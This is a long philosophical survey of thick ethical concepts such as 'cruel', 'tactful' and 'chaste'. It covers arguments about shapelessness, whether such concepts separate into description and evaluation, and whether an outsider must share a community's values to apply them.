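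Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that shapelessness violates the platitude that "predication supervenes on nature", as Tsu reports in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. The platitude means, roughly, that whether a word applies to a thing depends on what the thing is like, so "kind" can't be true of one act and false of another unless the acts differ in their nature. But this excludes an evaluative pattern only if an act's nature consists entirely of its non-evaluative features. McDowell would have rejected that assumption, and Tsu defends particularists against the objection.

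Another argument supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The child is a finite creature, and only light and sound reach her eyes and ears. Her brain somehow turns these into verdicts, so a finite procedure leads from non-evaluative information to those verdicts. The acts she would call kind therefore cannot be as patternless as lottery numbers.

This is a good reason to suspect that some pattern exists, at least in people's verdicts, but it gives the outsider only limited help. The procedure depends on everything the child has come to care about, and an outsider might have to reconstruct those concerns to use it, though a machine with enough verdicts to learn from might approximate them in another way. The procedure would also reproduce the child's mistakes, which someone who has mastered the extension of "kind" should be able to catch.

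People also argue about hard cases by comparing them. One parent says that keeping back the chocolate is no different from keeping back a toy, and the other looks for a difference. López de Sa (2008), in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, discusses a more limited form of particularism that the argument from supervenience does not affect. Jackson, Pettit and Smith objected that even this form was at odds with the central role of such comparisons in moral argument, and López de Sa replies that it can accommodate them. Comparing cases does seem to require less than a pattern running through all of them. The parents need to agree on what matters about chocolate and toys, but they don't need to know what either case has in common with forgetting to send an invitation.

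### What do funny things have in common?

Simon Blackburn, who gave shapelessness its name, did not think it counted against non-cognitivism. In 1981 he compared moral concepts with the comic. People laugh at puns, at a bishop with hiccups, at an actor who waits slightly too long before answering. It would be surprising if these shared a neutral feature that dull things lacked. One explanation is that our sense of humour groups them together. It has complicated causes and responds to many different things, so what we find funny forms an irregular class. This is simpler than the idea that the world contains a special property of funniness which a sense of humour detects, and few people draw that conclusion.

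If an attitude groups acts in the same way, we should expect cruel acts, too, to lack a pattern that an outsider could find. A non-cognitivist who thinks that our reactions group the acts can therefore predict this shapelessness. McDowell would also predict it, but because he thinks cruelty is a feature of acts that only people with a certain sensitivity can see. Shapelessness therefore favours neither view. It is a problem only for a non-cognitivist who thinks, as Hare did, that a neutral description groups the acts and the attitude comes afterwards.

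McDowell's defenders can reply that non-cognitivists have a reason to want the neutral description. As Blomberg reconstructs it, the argument is meant to show that non-cognitivists must divide concepts into two components if they are to treat moral discourse as rational, as most now want to. Kirchin makes a similar demand of everyone. Something must link the acts we call kind beyond our grouping them together, because people could group any two acts on a whim.

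People can make some mistakes about what is funny. A man may laugh at a funeral out of nerves when nothing is funny, and a woman may miss a joke she would have enjoyed if she had caught the pun. But people argue less about what is funny than about what is cruel. We don't usually ask someone to justify laughing at one pun and not at a very similar one, but we do ask him to justify condemning one farmer for beating a dog and excusing another who did much the same thing. Blackburn's comparison with the comic shows that a human reaction can produce a shapeless class, but it does not by itself show that such a reaction could support the kind of argument people expect to have about cruelty.

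The comic also raises a difficulty about what counts as a non-evaluative similarity. Funny things tend to make people laugh, and a psychologist could record laughter without finding anything funny. If making people laugh is a unifying similarity, the comic has a non-evaluative shape, though one defined partly by reference to us. On some views, human responses settle what a concept applies to. Väyrynen notes that these views lead to shapelessness only if the responses cannot be described in purely non-evaluative terms. Either way, knowing that funny things make the villagers laugh would not help a visitor with no sense of humour predict what they will laugh at next.

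### Horses, pains and old trees

Väyrynen's main objection is that outrunning may have nothing to do with evaluation. Philosophers have found it hard to define even "horse" or "red" in other terms. It is also hard to say what painful things share without using "painful" or an equivalent, and Väyrynen does not count "painful" as evaluative.

He takes another example from biology. Knocking out a gene may make no difference to how an organism develops, because other genes perform the same function, whereas removing a small group of cells may badly disrupt development. Biologists who classify organisms' structures may therefore be unable to say, in terms of genes and molecules, what all the structures of one type have in common. Nobody concludes that a person has to share the biologists' values to understand their classification.

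Väyrynen holds that the variety of cruel acts shows at most that nobody can specify what "cruel" applies to without using "cruel" or an equivalent. The same is true of many words, so it is not evidence of anything peculiar to evaluation. It also does not show that "cruel" is evaluative in meaning, which Väyrynen treats as a separate question.

Väyrynen presents defenders of shapelessness with a dilemma. If shapelessness is common outside ethics, it is unclear why it should have dramatic consequences within ethics when it has none elsewhere. For example, pains in creatures made of very different materials might have nothing physical in common, yet each pain could still be a physical event. If shapelessness is peculiar to evaluative concepts, its defenders need evidence for it other than outrunning. Väyrynen allows that they could escape the dilemma by holding that wherever shapelessness occurs,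 even in arithmetic, people can grasp the concepts only by taking part in the practice. McDowell might accept this, given what he wrote about adding 2, but Väyrynen thinks most of those who rely on shapelessness would not.

Roberts had anticipated part of this objection. She allowed that animals may share none of the features that make them animals. But they all share the property of being animals, which is non-evaluative, so "animal" has a non-evaluative shape. She thinks cruel acts are different because what unites them is evaluative. Väyrynen can reply that this assumes cruelty is an evaluative property. If it were not, cruel acts would share the non-evaluative property of being cruel, just as animals share the property of being animals. More examples of cruel acts will not settle the disagreement.

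People learn "horse" easily without being able to define it, so the lack of a definition for "cruel" is no reason to expect an outsider to fail to learn it. But the comparison with "painful" gives some reason for doubt. Someone who had never felt pain could learn that burns and toothache are painful, but she might misjudge a new case, such as a shoe that looks comfortable but rubs the heel. If so, mastering some words requires a certain kind of experience but no evaluation, and an outsider's failure with "lewd" might be due to a similar lack of experience.

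Väyrynen also argues that some apparent shapelessness is due to shifts in context. The trees we call old in a redwood forest are much older than the bumblebees we call old. An outsider would not find a single age at which all things count as old, but he might quickly find one within a particular context. Many thick words shift in a similar way. For example, a gift that counts as generous from a pauper may not count as generous from a millionaire.

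Suppose being selfish means preferring one's own happiness to some amount of greater happiness for other people. In a given context, there may be a definite amount beyond which the preference counts as selfish. All the selfish acts in that context then share a feature, exceeding that amount, which an outsider can understand without the concept of selfishness. A word like "courageous" may depend on several qualities, in which case the context would also have to settle how much weight each quality has.

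This makes the visitor's task look easier than it is, because he still has to find out what the amount is. If the villagers expect more of the miller than of his apprentice, and more in a bad winter than in a good one, the visitor must be able to work out the right amount for a situation he has not met before. He may be able to do this only by understanding why they mind about selfishness, in which case fixing the context only shifts his difficulty to finding the amount. Väyrynen leaves open exactly how contexts settle such things.

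### Kirchin's verdict

Kirchin thinks that thick concepts cannot be divided into a description and an evaluation, and he finds the idea of shapelessness appealing. But he concludes that the argument from shapelessness, as philosophers usually give it, is inadequate.

His main complaint is that the argument begs the question. It requires infinitely many ways of being kind, but the only evidence for this is the chocolate example, where the verdict changes a few times as new facts come in, and others like it. Anyone who believes that new facts could keep changing the verdict forever must already believe that kindness resists neutral description, which is the argument's conclusion. Claiming only that kindness probably resists neutral description does not help, because the evidence is the same. Someone with the opposite hunch can point out that scientists have often found unity in things that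 once seemed to have nothing in common.

Kirchin then offers a more modest version. An outsider who happened to find the right neutral pattern for "kind" could never be sure that he had, since the next case might not fit it. But ordinary people are fairly confident in their use of "kind". Kirchin argues that if we were all just following a neutral pattern, we would be in the outsider's position, and our confidence would be hard to explain.

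He admits this is not conclusive, because people may be following a neutral pattern that they cannot articulate. That possibility seems to weaken the argument considerably. People are confident that they recognise a friend's walk, and they stay confident when they find they cannot say how. Kirchin thinks a long enough series of examples might at least shift the burden of proof to those who believe in a neutral pattern, but he does not expect the examples to persuade them.

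Daniel Elstein suggested to Kirchin that new cases might eventually stop being surprising. After a few thousand verdicts, an outsider might have a summary that covered nearly every case he was likely to meet. Kirchin replies that cases an insider finds unsurprising may well surprise an outsider. Insiders find it obvious why a present from a grandmother matters and the colour of a cup does not, but the outsider has only a record of which facts have accompanied which verdicts.

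This disagreement is partly about what would happen if an outsider tried to learn the pattern. No trial could establish that kindness has no neutral pattern, since a visitor who failed after ten thousand cases might succeed after ten thousand more. If a visitor reliably judged varied new cases and caught some of the villagers' mistakes, that would be strong evidence that an outsider can learn the pattern. But we would first have to make sure that he had not come to understand what the villagers value in kindness along the way.

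## Can a thick concept be divided into a description and an evaluation?

If the visitor never learns to apply "kind", however many verdicts he collects, kindness may be a single evaluative idea with no parts, or he may have grasped only one part of the concept. Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, uses the word "delicious" to suggest that an evaluation can help determine what a word applies to and still be a separate component. Someone who knows only that "delicious" applies to food cannot predict which dishes a family will call delicious. Yet the word seems to divide easily into a description, that the thing is food, and an evaluation, that the speaker likes it.

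Separability is the view that a thick concept has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts. According to the rival view, inseparability, "cruel" expresses one evaluative concept, and no combination of "bad" with a neutral description is equivalent to it. Non-cognitivists have usually accepted separability, but so did Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, who thought that moral judgments express beliefs. The question of whether outsiders can master a thick concept therefore arises for cognitivists as well as non-cognitivists.

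### Three analyses of "tactful"

A dinner guest knows that his hostess's husband has just left her, and when someone mentions marriage he starts talking about the garden. He is being tactful. As a first attempt at the neutral part of the concept, let T stand for "steers the conversation away from a painful subject". The guest's remark is T, and it is good, but being T and being good are not enough for tact. A guest who interrupts to say that the curtains are on fire also steers the conversation away from marriage, and it is good that he does, but not for that reason. This is why the simple analysis, which Roberts attributes to Hare, connects the two parts:

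1. x is tactful if and only if x is T, and x is good because it is T.

If "tactful" combines a description with an evaluation, then given Hare's demand for consistency, an outsider needs to know only the description to master the word. If nobody could master it that way, the disentangling argument defeats this analysis.

The T suggested above is certainly wrong. It fits a doctor who steers a frightened patient away from the subject of her tumour, but he is not being tactful. Hare could reply that we have chosen the wrong description, and he did not think the right one had to be put in other words. We can use the thick word itself without praise, by saying "courageous" in a flat tone or putting it in quotation marks. Millgram points out that an outsider might be able to learn such a muted word even though it comes from the ordinary one, as programmers learn "debugging" without thinking about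 insects. But it is hard to see how anyone could understand "hat-rack" without understanding "hat". Hare needs the muted "tactful" to be learnable without the ordinary word, but McDowell suspected that understanding it would depend on understanding the ordinary word, as with "hat-rack" and "hat".

The second analysis keeps both parts but drops Hare's requirement of consistency:

2. x is tactful if and only if x is T, and x is good because it is T, where no rule settles when being T makes an act good.

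On this analysis, the guest's act and the doctor's act are both T, but only the guest's is good because it is T. An outsider who could identify every T act would still mistakenly call the doctor tactful. To avoid the mistake, he would have to judge in each case whether changing the subject was good because it was T.

The argument works only if no rule determines the exceptions. Suppose the only exceptions were medical consultations and evidence given in court. We could then define a longer description, "steers the conversation away from a painful subject, but not in a consultation or a court". That would return us to Hare's analysis, and the outsider could apply "tactful" by checking whether the longer description fit.

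In the third analysis, T is only a general kind of property, such as having something to do with concern for other people's feelings:

3. x is tactful if and only if x is good, and x has some properties of kind T that make anything that has them good.

The meaning of "tactful" does not list the properties that make a tactful act good. Someone who understands the word knows that they are, roughly, ways of showing concern, but still has to find out which ones.

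Roberts concludes that the disentangling argument defeats only the first analysis, though she does not claim that either of the others is correct. The third seems more vulnerable to the argument than the second. If certain properties make every act that has them tactful, then some neutral description applies to exactly the tactful acts, and a very patient outsider might discover it. Roberts accepts that on this analysis the outsider's success would be very unlikely rather than impossible. The third analysis therefore escapes the argument only if McDowell's premise is about how hard the outsider's task would be, which is also the easier claim to believe.

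### Sneering at Pavarotti

Simon Blackburn's 1992 reply to the argument has roughly the form of the second analysis. He imagined people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. The tenor Luciano Pavarotti was fat, but these people might not apply the word to him, because he was "so transcendentally uncontemptible in other ways". Their word clearly has two parts, a description and a sneer, but the sneer helps determine whom it applies to. An outsider who correctly noticed that everyone they sneered at was fat could still wrongly expect them to sneer at Pavarotti.

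He could add an exception for great singers, but the sneerers might also spare a heroic fireman and still sneer at a great singer who cheated his staff. To predict whom they will sneer at, he has to see what cancels contempt, but it isn't obvious that he has to feel any. Many readers who despise nobody for being fat can see at once why someone who did might make an exception for Pavarotti. But contempt is a familiar feeling, so the case doesn't show whether someone who had never come across it could do the same.

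The sneering word may also be true of Pavarotti, and the sneerers may just prefer not to use it. Väyrynen points out in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* that people sometimes withhold a word because it would be misleading or out of place, not because they think it false. If that is what happens here, the sneer affects only what people say, and the outsider who calls Pavarotti fat in the sneering sense has made a social mistake but is not wrong about what the word applies to.

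Stephan Burton suggested a similar analysis in the same year. In his view, a thick word means that something is good or bad "in virtue of some particular instance" of a description. To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in a certain way because of the particular way the agent puts herself first. Suppose a manager takes a day off when she could instead have given one to each of two colleagues. We might not call her selfish, but we might if there were seven colleagues. She puts herself first in both cases, and the meaning of "selfish" does not include the further facts that make the difference. According to Elstein and Hurka's *From thick to thin* (2009), Burton denied that any narrower property is shared by all and only the instances of a description that make things good or bad.

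An outsider would therefore have to judge each instance separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what determines which further facts matter, and whether anyone could identify them without already understanding the thick word. If we can pick out the relevant facts about the manager only by asking whether they make her selfish, Burton's analysis does not help the outsider start judging instances.

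### Leaving the details to evaluation

Elstein and Hurka develop a version of the third analysis. They imagine two people who disagree about distributive justice. One thinks that a just distribution of happiness is an equal one, and the other thinks that people should get happiness in proportion to their merit. If "just" meant "equal, and good for being equal" to one of them and "proportioned to merit, and good for being so" to the other, they would be using different concepts, and they could not disagree about whether a single concept applied to a given distribution. Elstein and Hurka think that both use the word in roughly this sense:

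x is distributively just if and only if x is good, and x has some properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with those properties good.

The description excludes many things. Helping a stranger is not distributively just, because it is not a distribution, and the generosity of the people who bring about a distribution does not make it just. But to tell whether equal shares are just, an outsider also has to know which properties make distributions good.

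"Selfish" can work in the same way when we apply it to acts regardless of motive. A strict impartialist thinks it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for other people. Someone who thinks we may favour ourselves to some extent will disagree, but may well agree that it is selfish to choose 10 units over 1,000. Both know that the word is about putting one's own happiness first, but they disagree about when doing so is wrong.

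Jonathan Dancy, who defends inseparability, objected to analyses of this kind. He said he did not understand the notion of "not enough descriptive meaning", since any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka's reply, that it would be the wrong word, seems to answer him. The descriptive part of "distributively just", for example, picks out all distributions, including unjust ones, so a word with only that meaning would not mean "distributively just".

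Väyrynen raises a harder problem. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus despises justice and also disagrees with its admirers about what it is. If "just" partly means "good", it is hard to see how he can despise justice without contradicting himself or changing the subject, yet he seems to do neither. Elstein and Hurka built "good" into the meaning partly to explain how people with different standards can disagree about justice, but Thrasymachus disagrees without accepting that justice is good.

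Allan Gibbard's analysis of "lewd" (1992) has much the same structure, with a feeling in place of "good" or "wrong". He calls the feeling L-censoriousness, the special kind of shock and censure people feel when they find something lewd. Roughly, an act is lewd if it passes certain limits on sexual display and the agent deserves this feeling because of that. People who pass those limits must also deserve the feeling in general, and any further grounds for this must apply specially to sexual displays. A naked cyclist who blocks an ambulance deserves blame for blocking it, but a clothed cyclist would too, so that blame does not make the ride lewd.

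An outsider who understands this description knows that beating one's wife is not lewd, but he doesn't know where the limits on sexual display lie. To find out, he has to ask which displays warrant the feeling. A visitor to Gibbard's Kumi, by contrast, could pick out the gopa killings without any interest in the glory.

Elstein and Hurka say that if we replace the special feeling with plain wrongness, Gibbard's analysis is essentially theirs. But a man who has never been shocked by anything sexual may still understand wrongness well, which gives him a starting point on their version. On Gibbard's version, he also needs some understanding of the shock. And because Gibbard is a non-cognitivist, he thinks that judging a feeling warranted expresses one's acceptance of certain norms. A visitor who rejects the villagers' norms could therefore report what those norms condemn, but he could not sincerely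 call anything lewd himself.

### Evaluations inside the description

Elstein and Hurka doubt that this pattern is enough for virtues such as courage and integrity, so they propose another. Courage involves accepting harm or the risk of it, but someone who dies rather than hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. The Spartans who held the pass at Thermopylae were courageous, because saving Greek civilisation was a much greater good than their deaths were an evil. For cases like these, Elstein and Hurka suggest roughly the following:

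x is courageous if and only if x is good because, in doing x, the agent accepts harm or risk for the sake of goods that outweigh it.

This contains one evaluation of the act and another, which they call embedded, of what the agent is trying to achieve. Integrity has the same structure. It involves sticking to a goal despite temptation, but the goal has to be important, so a man who goes on collecting beer mats while the Nazis rise to power does not show integrity.

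An outsider can form a view about the embedded evaluation before he has any view about courage. If Greek civilisation was worth dying for, it was also worth supporting in peacetime, when doing so carried no risk. An outsider who thinks military honour is nonsense might therefore identify the courageous acts in a war quite well, if he has sensible views about what is worth dying for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about analyses in which moral goodness helps to fix the extension of "chaste". On these analyses, an outsider who could not tell what the word applies to would be a very strange person, unable to accept the point of "morally good" even in imagination.

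Embedded evaluations also help answer an objection from Hilary Putnam. He argued that "causes deep suffering" could not be the descriptive part of "cruel". Surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but they were not normally cruel. And someone who debauches a young person to stop him fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer the surgeon example by requiring that the cruel person either wants the suffering or is indifferent to it. They answer the talent example by replacing "suffering" with "evil". An outsider then has to know that losing a talent is an evil, or at least the loss of a great good, but he doesn't have to know in advance that causing the loss is cruel.

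The analysis of courage is less convincing as it stands, because many people would call a soldier courageous even if he fought for an unjust cause. Elstein and Hurka can accommodate some of these soldiers, since they leave open whether the goal must be good or the agent need only blamelessly believe that it is. They offer their analyses only as sketches, but a sketch is enough to show that the disentangling argument does not rule out every analysis with separate parts.

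### Is "tactful" a single evaluation?

Williams wrote that thick notions "seem to express a union of fact and value" (quoted in Davis 2022, *Thick concepts and reasons for action*). He thought that philosophers had brought the distinction between fact and value to language rather than finding it there. Nobody who calls a man a coward notices himself first describing the man and then condemning him, but nobody who calls a soup delicious notices two steps either.

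Williams thought that an observer must at least imagine a concept's evaluative point, and Millgram asks what would follow if that were true. If the evaluative perspective doesn't help determine what the concept applies to, perhaps people need it only as motivation, just as someone bored by stamps might never master the jargon of stamp collecting. If it does help, thick concepts may be like "delicious", with two parts that both matter. Millgram points out that we could not discover anything without a liver, yet most facts are not about livers. Similarly, needing a perspective to see certain facts does not make the perspective part of those facts.

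Defenders of inseparability sometimes argue from the claim that no set of rules captures the use of a thick word. Elstein and Hurka reply that if no rules capture what is good, none will capture any concept that has goodness as a part. Separability therefore predicts that "tactful" will resist rules if "good" does.

Roberts agrees that inseparability requires more than shapelessness. Someone could accept that the properties that make tactful acts good have no neutral pattern, and still analyse tact as goodness due to properties of a certain kind. To rule this out, a defender of inseparability has to say that calling an act tactful evaluates it without calling it good. Kirchin holds a view of this sort, on which thick concepts are as purely evaluative as thin ones but more specific.

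Examples give this view some support. Roberts observes that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, to stay and draw attention to oneself, or even to interrupt someone rudely if he is about to make an embarrassing mistake. It is hard to find one neutral property that all these acts share, even if we allow that some tactless acts have it too. Some thick words also seem to praise in one setting and criticise in another. Davis notes that we may worry about someone who is extravagant with money, but that a Christmas pantomime would be poorer without extravagant costumes. The costumes are hard to explain if "extravagant" always means "bad in a certain way". However, philosophers who think that the evaluation is not part of the word's meaning at all can explain them too.

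The main difficulty for inseparability is explaining what makes "tactful" evaluative if it does not involve "good" or "bad". Dancy answers that some concepts matter to action in their own right. It matters that a jug contains water if someone is thirsty or has a fire to put out, but we need no such explanation of why it matters that an act is courageous. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some philosophers think an act's courage, too, gives a person a reason only if it connects with something he already wants.

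Kirchin responds by counting many more concepts as evaluative, including "macabre" and "contorted". He suggests "similar" and "relevant" as more radical cases. This makes inseparability easier to believe but perhaps less interesting. If judging that something is relevant is an evaluation, then a visitor evaluates when he decides which features are relevant to whether something is a chair. He learns "chair" easily, so the need to evaluate would not by itself explain why he has trouble with "tactful".

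Elstein and Hurka add that separability explains connections between thick concepts well. If the Spartans were courageous to defend Greece, they would also have shown integrity by refusing a bribe to leave, and the explanation in both cases is that Greece was worth defending. Some opponents might accept that "good" occurs in both analyses but say that each concept has its own standard of goodness. They would then have to allow that someone could know that a goal was worth dying for without knowing whether it was worth sticking to. Other opponents might avoid this odd result by rejecting the analyses altogether, but they would need a reason to do so, and the disentangling argument does not provide one.

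### What the outsider has to work out

The outsider can ignore the evaluation on Hare's analysis, but on most of the other analyses he has to work out what merits it, for example when it is good to change the subject, what cancels contempt, or which goals are worth a life. If the description and the evaluation are inseparable, he has to ask what counts as tact in each new case, and he cannot get the answer from any prior idea of goodness.

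What an outsider needs to know depends on whose standard he is trying to apply. Elstein and Hurka distinguish the extension that a community intends a word to have from the extension it actually has. Knowing the intended extension requires knowing what the community values, while knowing the actual extension requires knowing what is in fact good or bad.

Suppose villagers share out grain according to merit, measured by days worked in the fields, and call this just. A visitor thinks everyone should get the same amount. Without agreeing that merit matters, he can learn their standard, predict who will get what, and correct them when they count a day that someone didn't work.

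But suppose the villagers give nothing to a woman who spent the harvest nursing their sick. They have made no mistake by the standard of days worked in the fields. To call the division unjust anyway, the visitor has to decide what makes a distribution good, and it is hard to see how he could do that without making an evaluation of his own. He might instead ask what people who care about merit ought to think about nursing, and tell the villagers that they have misunderstood their own ideal. The analyses do not settle whether he could answer that question without caring about merit himself.

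## Must an outsider share the outlook, or only imagine it?

Anthropologists often learn words that condemn things they don't object to themselves. A researcher might spend two years on an island where eating shark is taboo, and come home able to say who may not eat it and what a guest who carelessly does so must do afterwards, without ever feeling that eating shark is wrong. If nobody could learn a thick concept without accepting its evaluation, she must either have misunderstood the islanders or have come to share their view without noticing, and neither seems likely.

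Kirchin points out that the same problem arises with neighbours and close relatives. A father may learn quite well what his daughter will find "cringe" without sharing her attitude.

The problem looks worse for defenders of inseparability. They say that human interests determine what a thick concept applies to, which may suggest that only people with those interests could tell what it applies to. Defenders of separability seem to have an easier explanation, in which the researcher describes in neutral terms everything the islanders call taboo and then decides whether to disapprove of it. But if her description is a list that she can't continue, it won't help her with the next case, so both sides have to explain how she gets new cases right.

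### Williams's observer

Williams thought the observer must grasp a concept's evaluative point in imagination but need not share the evaluation. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, quotes Williams's phrase for such a person, a "sympathetic but nonidentified observer". The observer is sympathetic because she can look at a situation as the islanders would, and nonidentified because she doesn't live that way herself.

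Suppose the islanders believe that drowned fishermen live on in sharks. A canoe builder smooths a paddle with dried sharkskin, and the researcher wonders whether he has broken the taboo. Her notes cover only eating shark, but she can ask herself how someone with that belief would feel about using the skin this way, and whether it would matter that the builder had found the shark already dead on the beach. She may guess wrong, but she can think the question through without holding the belief herself.

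Williams's observer is supposed to avoid two failures of anthropologists that Clifford Geertz described in a passage Williams quoted. One is to produce "an ethnography of witchcraft as written by a witch", who knows what it is like to believe in spells but can't step back from the belief. The other is to produce one "as written by a geometer", who records where people stood and for how long but misses what they were afraid of.

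Kirchin mentions pretence and role-play as well as imagination, and leaves open exactly how these differ. An account of the differences would be useful, because someone could object that imagining a disapproval vividly enough to make predictions from it is already a way of sharing it. But people who work out what would offend a touchy friend don't normally take offence themselves. They need to know how offence works and what the friend is touchy about.

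### Taboo and schmaboo

The researcher already knows what it is to respect the dead, and this probably helps her with sharks. Williams reported the idea that nobody could pick up a concept "unless one shared its evaluative interest", by which he may have meant either the particular evaluation or some more general interest behind it. Kirchin prefers the second reading and illustrates it with two imaginary peoples.

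The first group has our concept of taboo but applies it to foods, games and sexual orientations that the anthropologist would never have thought taboo. Calling something taboo means that it breaks a serious rule and that serious consequences are likely to follow, not just that it isn't allowed. The anthropologist already has this concept, so she can understand why the group reacts as it does, even if some of its verdicts surprise her.

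The second people have a concept that Kirchin calls "schmaboo". It resembles taboo, but it applies only to the activities of physically disabled people, doesn't apply after dark, and carries the death penalty. The anthropologist has no such concept and would be appalled to find herself using it. Still, she knows what it is to blame someone, to set a limit, and to think that certain people in certain circumstances have gone beyond it. Kirchin thinks she can begin from these concerns and work out by comparison how schmaboo differs from any concept of her own.

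There may be no sharp line between these cases. Two colleagues may both use "taboo" but disagree about a few examples. If they disagreed about more, we might say they had different conceptions of taboo, and if they disagreed about more still, different concepts. Kirchin doubts that anyone could state a general test and expects anthropologists to decide case by case.

Kirchin explains how the anthropologist could begin to learn the concept, but it is less clear that a general concern would be enough for her to master it. She could memorise the oddest features of schmaboo, such as a rule that lapses at nightfall. A harder case is a man who has broken his leg and will be walking again by spring. To know whether his activities are schmaboo, she needs to know why the people single out the disabled. They may fear that disability is catching, or they may think it a punishment from the gods, and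 her experience of blaming and setting limits won't tell her which. She has to find out what worries these people in particular and then imagine having that worry.

Kirchin also asks whether the outsider could manage with purely neutral concepts. A friendly insider might help her write down all the relevant facts, but Kirchin doubts that she could go on confidently once the insider had left. He thinks concepts such as "chair", "table", "left" and "right" are a poor basis for understanding a society, and he isn't sure that even "forbidden" and "veto" are free of evaluation. This last doubt seems exaggerated, since a visitor can record that a golf club forbids brown shoes without evaluating the shoes, the club or the rule. But the visitor couldn't tell from that rule alone how members would view dark red shoes.

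### Does understanding someone require agreeing with them?

Some philosophers have argued that the anthropologist must share more of the islanders' values than she thinks. Their argument starts from Donald Davidson's account of how anyone could interpret an unknown language. Suppose the islanders say "lomu" whenever rain begins. The anthropologist concludes that "lomu" means it is raining, but only because she assumes that they have noticed the rain and are speaking sincerely. If she thought they were usually wrong about the weather, the word could mean almost anything. To interpret people, she has to suppose that most of their beliefs are true, as far as she can judge.

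Susan Hurley extended this argument to ethics. If the researcher translates a word as "cruel", she must think the islanders are mostly right about what is cruel. If they applied the word mainly to sunsets and birthday presents, she would have to conclude she had mistranslated it. So if she understands their ethical words, she will agree with most of what they say with them. On this argument, values she understands can't be very alien to her, and she must sincerely accept them.

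Gopal Sreenivasan replied in 2001 that we can understand other people's values without accepting them, while still regarding them as alien. Kirchin agrees, but thinks Sreenivasan is too hard on the view he attacks. Sreenivasan took that view to imply descriptive equivalence, the claim that every thick concept has a neutral match, and Kirchin doesn't think it does.

Sreenivasan's conclusion seems right, because the researcher needs less agreement than Hurley's argument demands. The researcher's translation of "taboo" is credible because the islanders' verdicts make sense given other things they believe and want. She shares many of these, such as the beliefs that the fishermen drowned and that the dead deserve respect. She doesn't believe there is anything of the fishermen in the sharks, so she doesn't think eating shark shows disrespect. The translation would be doubtful only if she could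 find no connection between what the islanders condemn and anything she could imagine minding. She would then have some reason to doubt that their word was a condemnation. Davidson's argument may therefore limit how alien an intelligible set of values could be, without requiring the researcher to accept any particular value in it.

It is harder to decide whether an outsider who understands a community's verdicts can call them true. Suppose a sect calls a woman chaste, and a researcher who sees nothing good in chastity can tell that the woman meets the sect's standards for it. If the researcher says the sect's judgment is true, she seems to be saying that the woman is chaste, and so giving the praise she wanted to avoid. Moore refers to a principle that Williams discussed, on which nobody can say that another person has spoken truly unless she could say something tantamount to it herself.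 Whether the researcher can call the judgment true without praising the woman depends largely on how close her own statement would have to be to the sect's.

### Engaged and disengaged

Moore argues that the researcher can see that the members of the sect know something without sharing that knowledge herself. She can learn enough about their history and way of life to understand how the concept works for them, and enough about the woman to see that the facts warrant their calling her chaste. It is as if she mentioned the concept without ever using it. We use the word "cats" when we say that cats have four legs, and mention it when we say that "cats" has four letters.

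In later work Moore distinguishes between an engaged and a disengaged grasp of a concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand the people who apply it. Someone with an engaged grasp can do both and also lives by the concept. Moore's example is the Jewish Sabbath. A neighbour who isn't Jewish may know what counts as work on the Sabbath, and what keeping it means to the family next door, without keeping it himself.

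According to Thomas, in *Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts*, Moore holds that possessing a concept within a social practice involves practical commitments. If so, these commitments must come with the engaged grasp of the concept, since the neighbour breaks no commitment by mowing. An outsider without these commitments can still master the concept in the ordinary sense.

The Sabbath is a rather favourable example, because generations of scholars have written down what it forbids. When electric light arrived, rabbis argued about whether switching it on was like kindling a fire, and an unbelieving historian can follow the arguments and might contribute one. Concepts like "lewd" and "tactful" have no such written record, so the disengaged observer has to rely much more on imagination to apply them. Her success with the Sabbath is therefore only weak evidence that she would succeed with them.

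Williams compared the outsider to a former pupil of a school where only current pupils may call the sick bay by its nickname. The former pupil can see that what the pupils say about the sick bay is true, although he may no longer say it in their words. Moore thinks this comparison only partly succeeds, because the former pupil can say exactly what the pupils know by using the ordinary name, whereas Williams denied that there was any neutral way of saying what people know when they know that someone is chaste.

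Moore offers an alternative comparison with tense. In 1960 people knew that nobody had walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can't truly make that judgment now, because we no longer occupy their position in time. We can say that nobody had walked on the moon before 1969, but the people of 1960 weren't thinking about 1969, and some philosophers would deny that our sentence expresses what they knew. Moore suggests that someone who has given up an ethical outlook can similarly see that the judgments people make within it are knowledge, but can't make them herself.

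We can easily say when the sentence "nobody has ever walked on the moon" was true, though it is false now. If the outsider's position is like ours, she could know exactly whom the insiders can truly call chaste, even if she can't judge for herself that someone is chaste. But we use tense ourselves to say what has and hasn't happened, so the comparison with tense can't show that someone who makes no evaluations like the insiders' could do as well.

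### A society without "good" and "bad"

Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members all live in much the same way and hardly ever reflect on it. They use thick concepts but no thin ones. They might say that a woman is chaste or that her uncle is a coward, but it never occurs to them to ask whether chastity is good or whether they ought to despise cowards. Williams thought such people could have ethical knowledge. If the woman has lived as the concept requires and her neighbours judge her chaste for that reason, they know that she is chaste.

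Suppose a girl in the village hears from a pedlar how people live in the city, and begins to wonder whether it is right to sort women into chaste and unchaste. She decides it isn't, and eventually stops thinking of anyone as chaste. She has learned nothing new about the miller's daughter, but she no longer judges that the daughter is chaste, so on Williams's view she no longer knows it. He concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

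Reflection can destroy knowledge in less interesting ways. Moore mentions a juggler who drops everything when he thinks about what his hands are doing, and a flustered examinee who is about to write the correct answer, "Early Gothic", until she starts to worry. Both might recover while still reflecting. In Williams's cases, if reflection destroys the knowledge, the person can't get it back while she keeps reflecting, because she has lost the concept she used to express it.

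The girl has become an outsider and has lost the concept, but in the cases Williams describes, she can still see that her old judgments were knowledge. She could hardly see this if she had no idea which women the word was true of. So she must have kept something very like Moore's disengaged grasp and lost only the ability to make the judgments in her own voice. If Williams is right about her, an outsider can know a good deal about a concept's extension.

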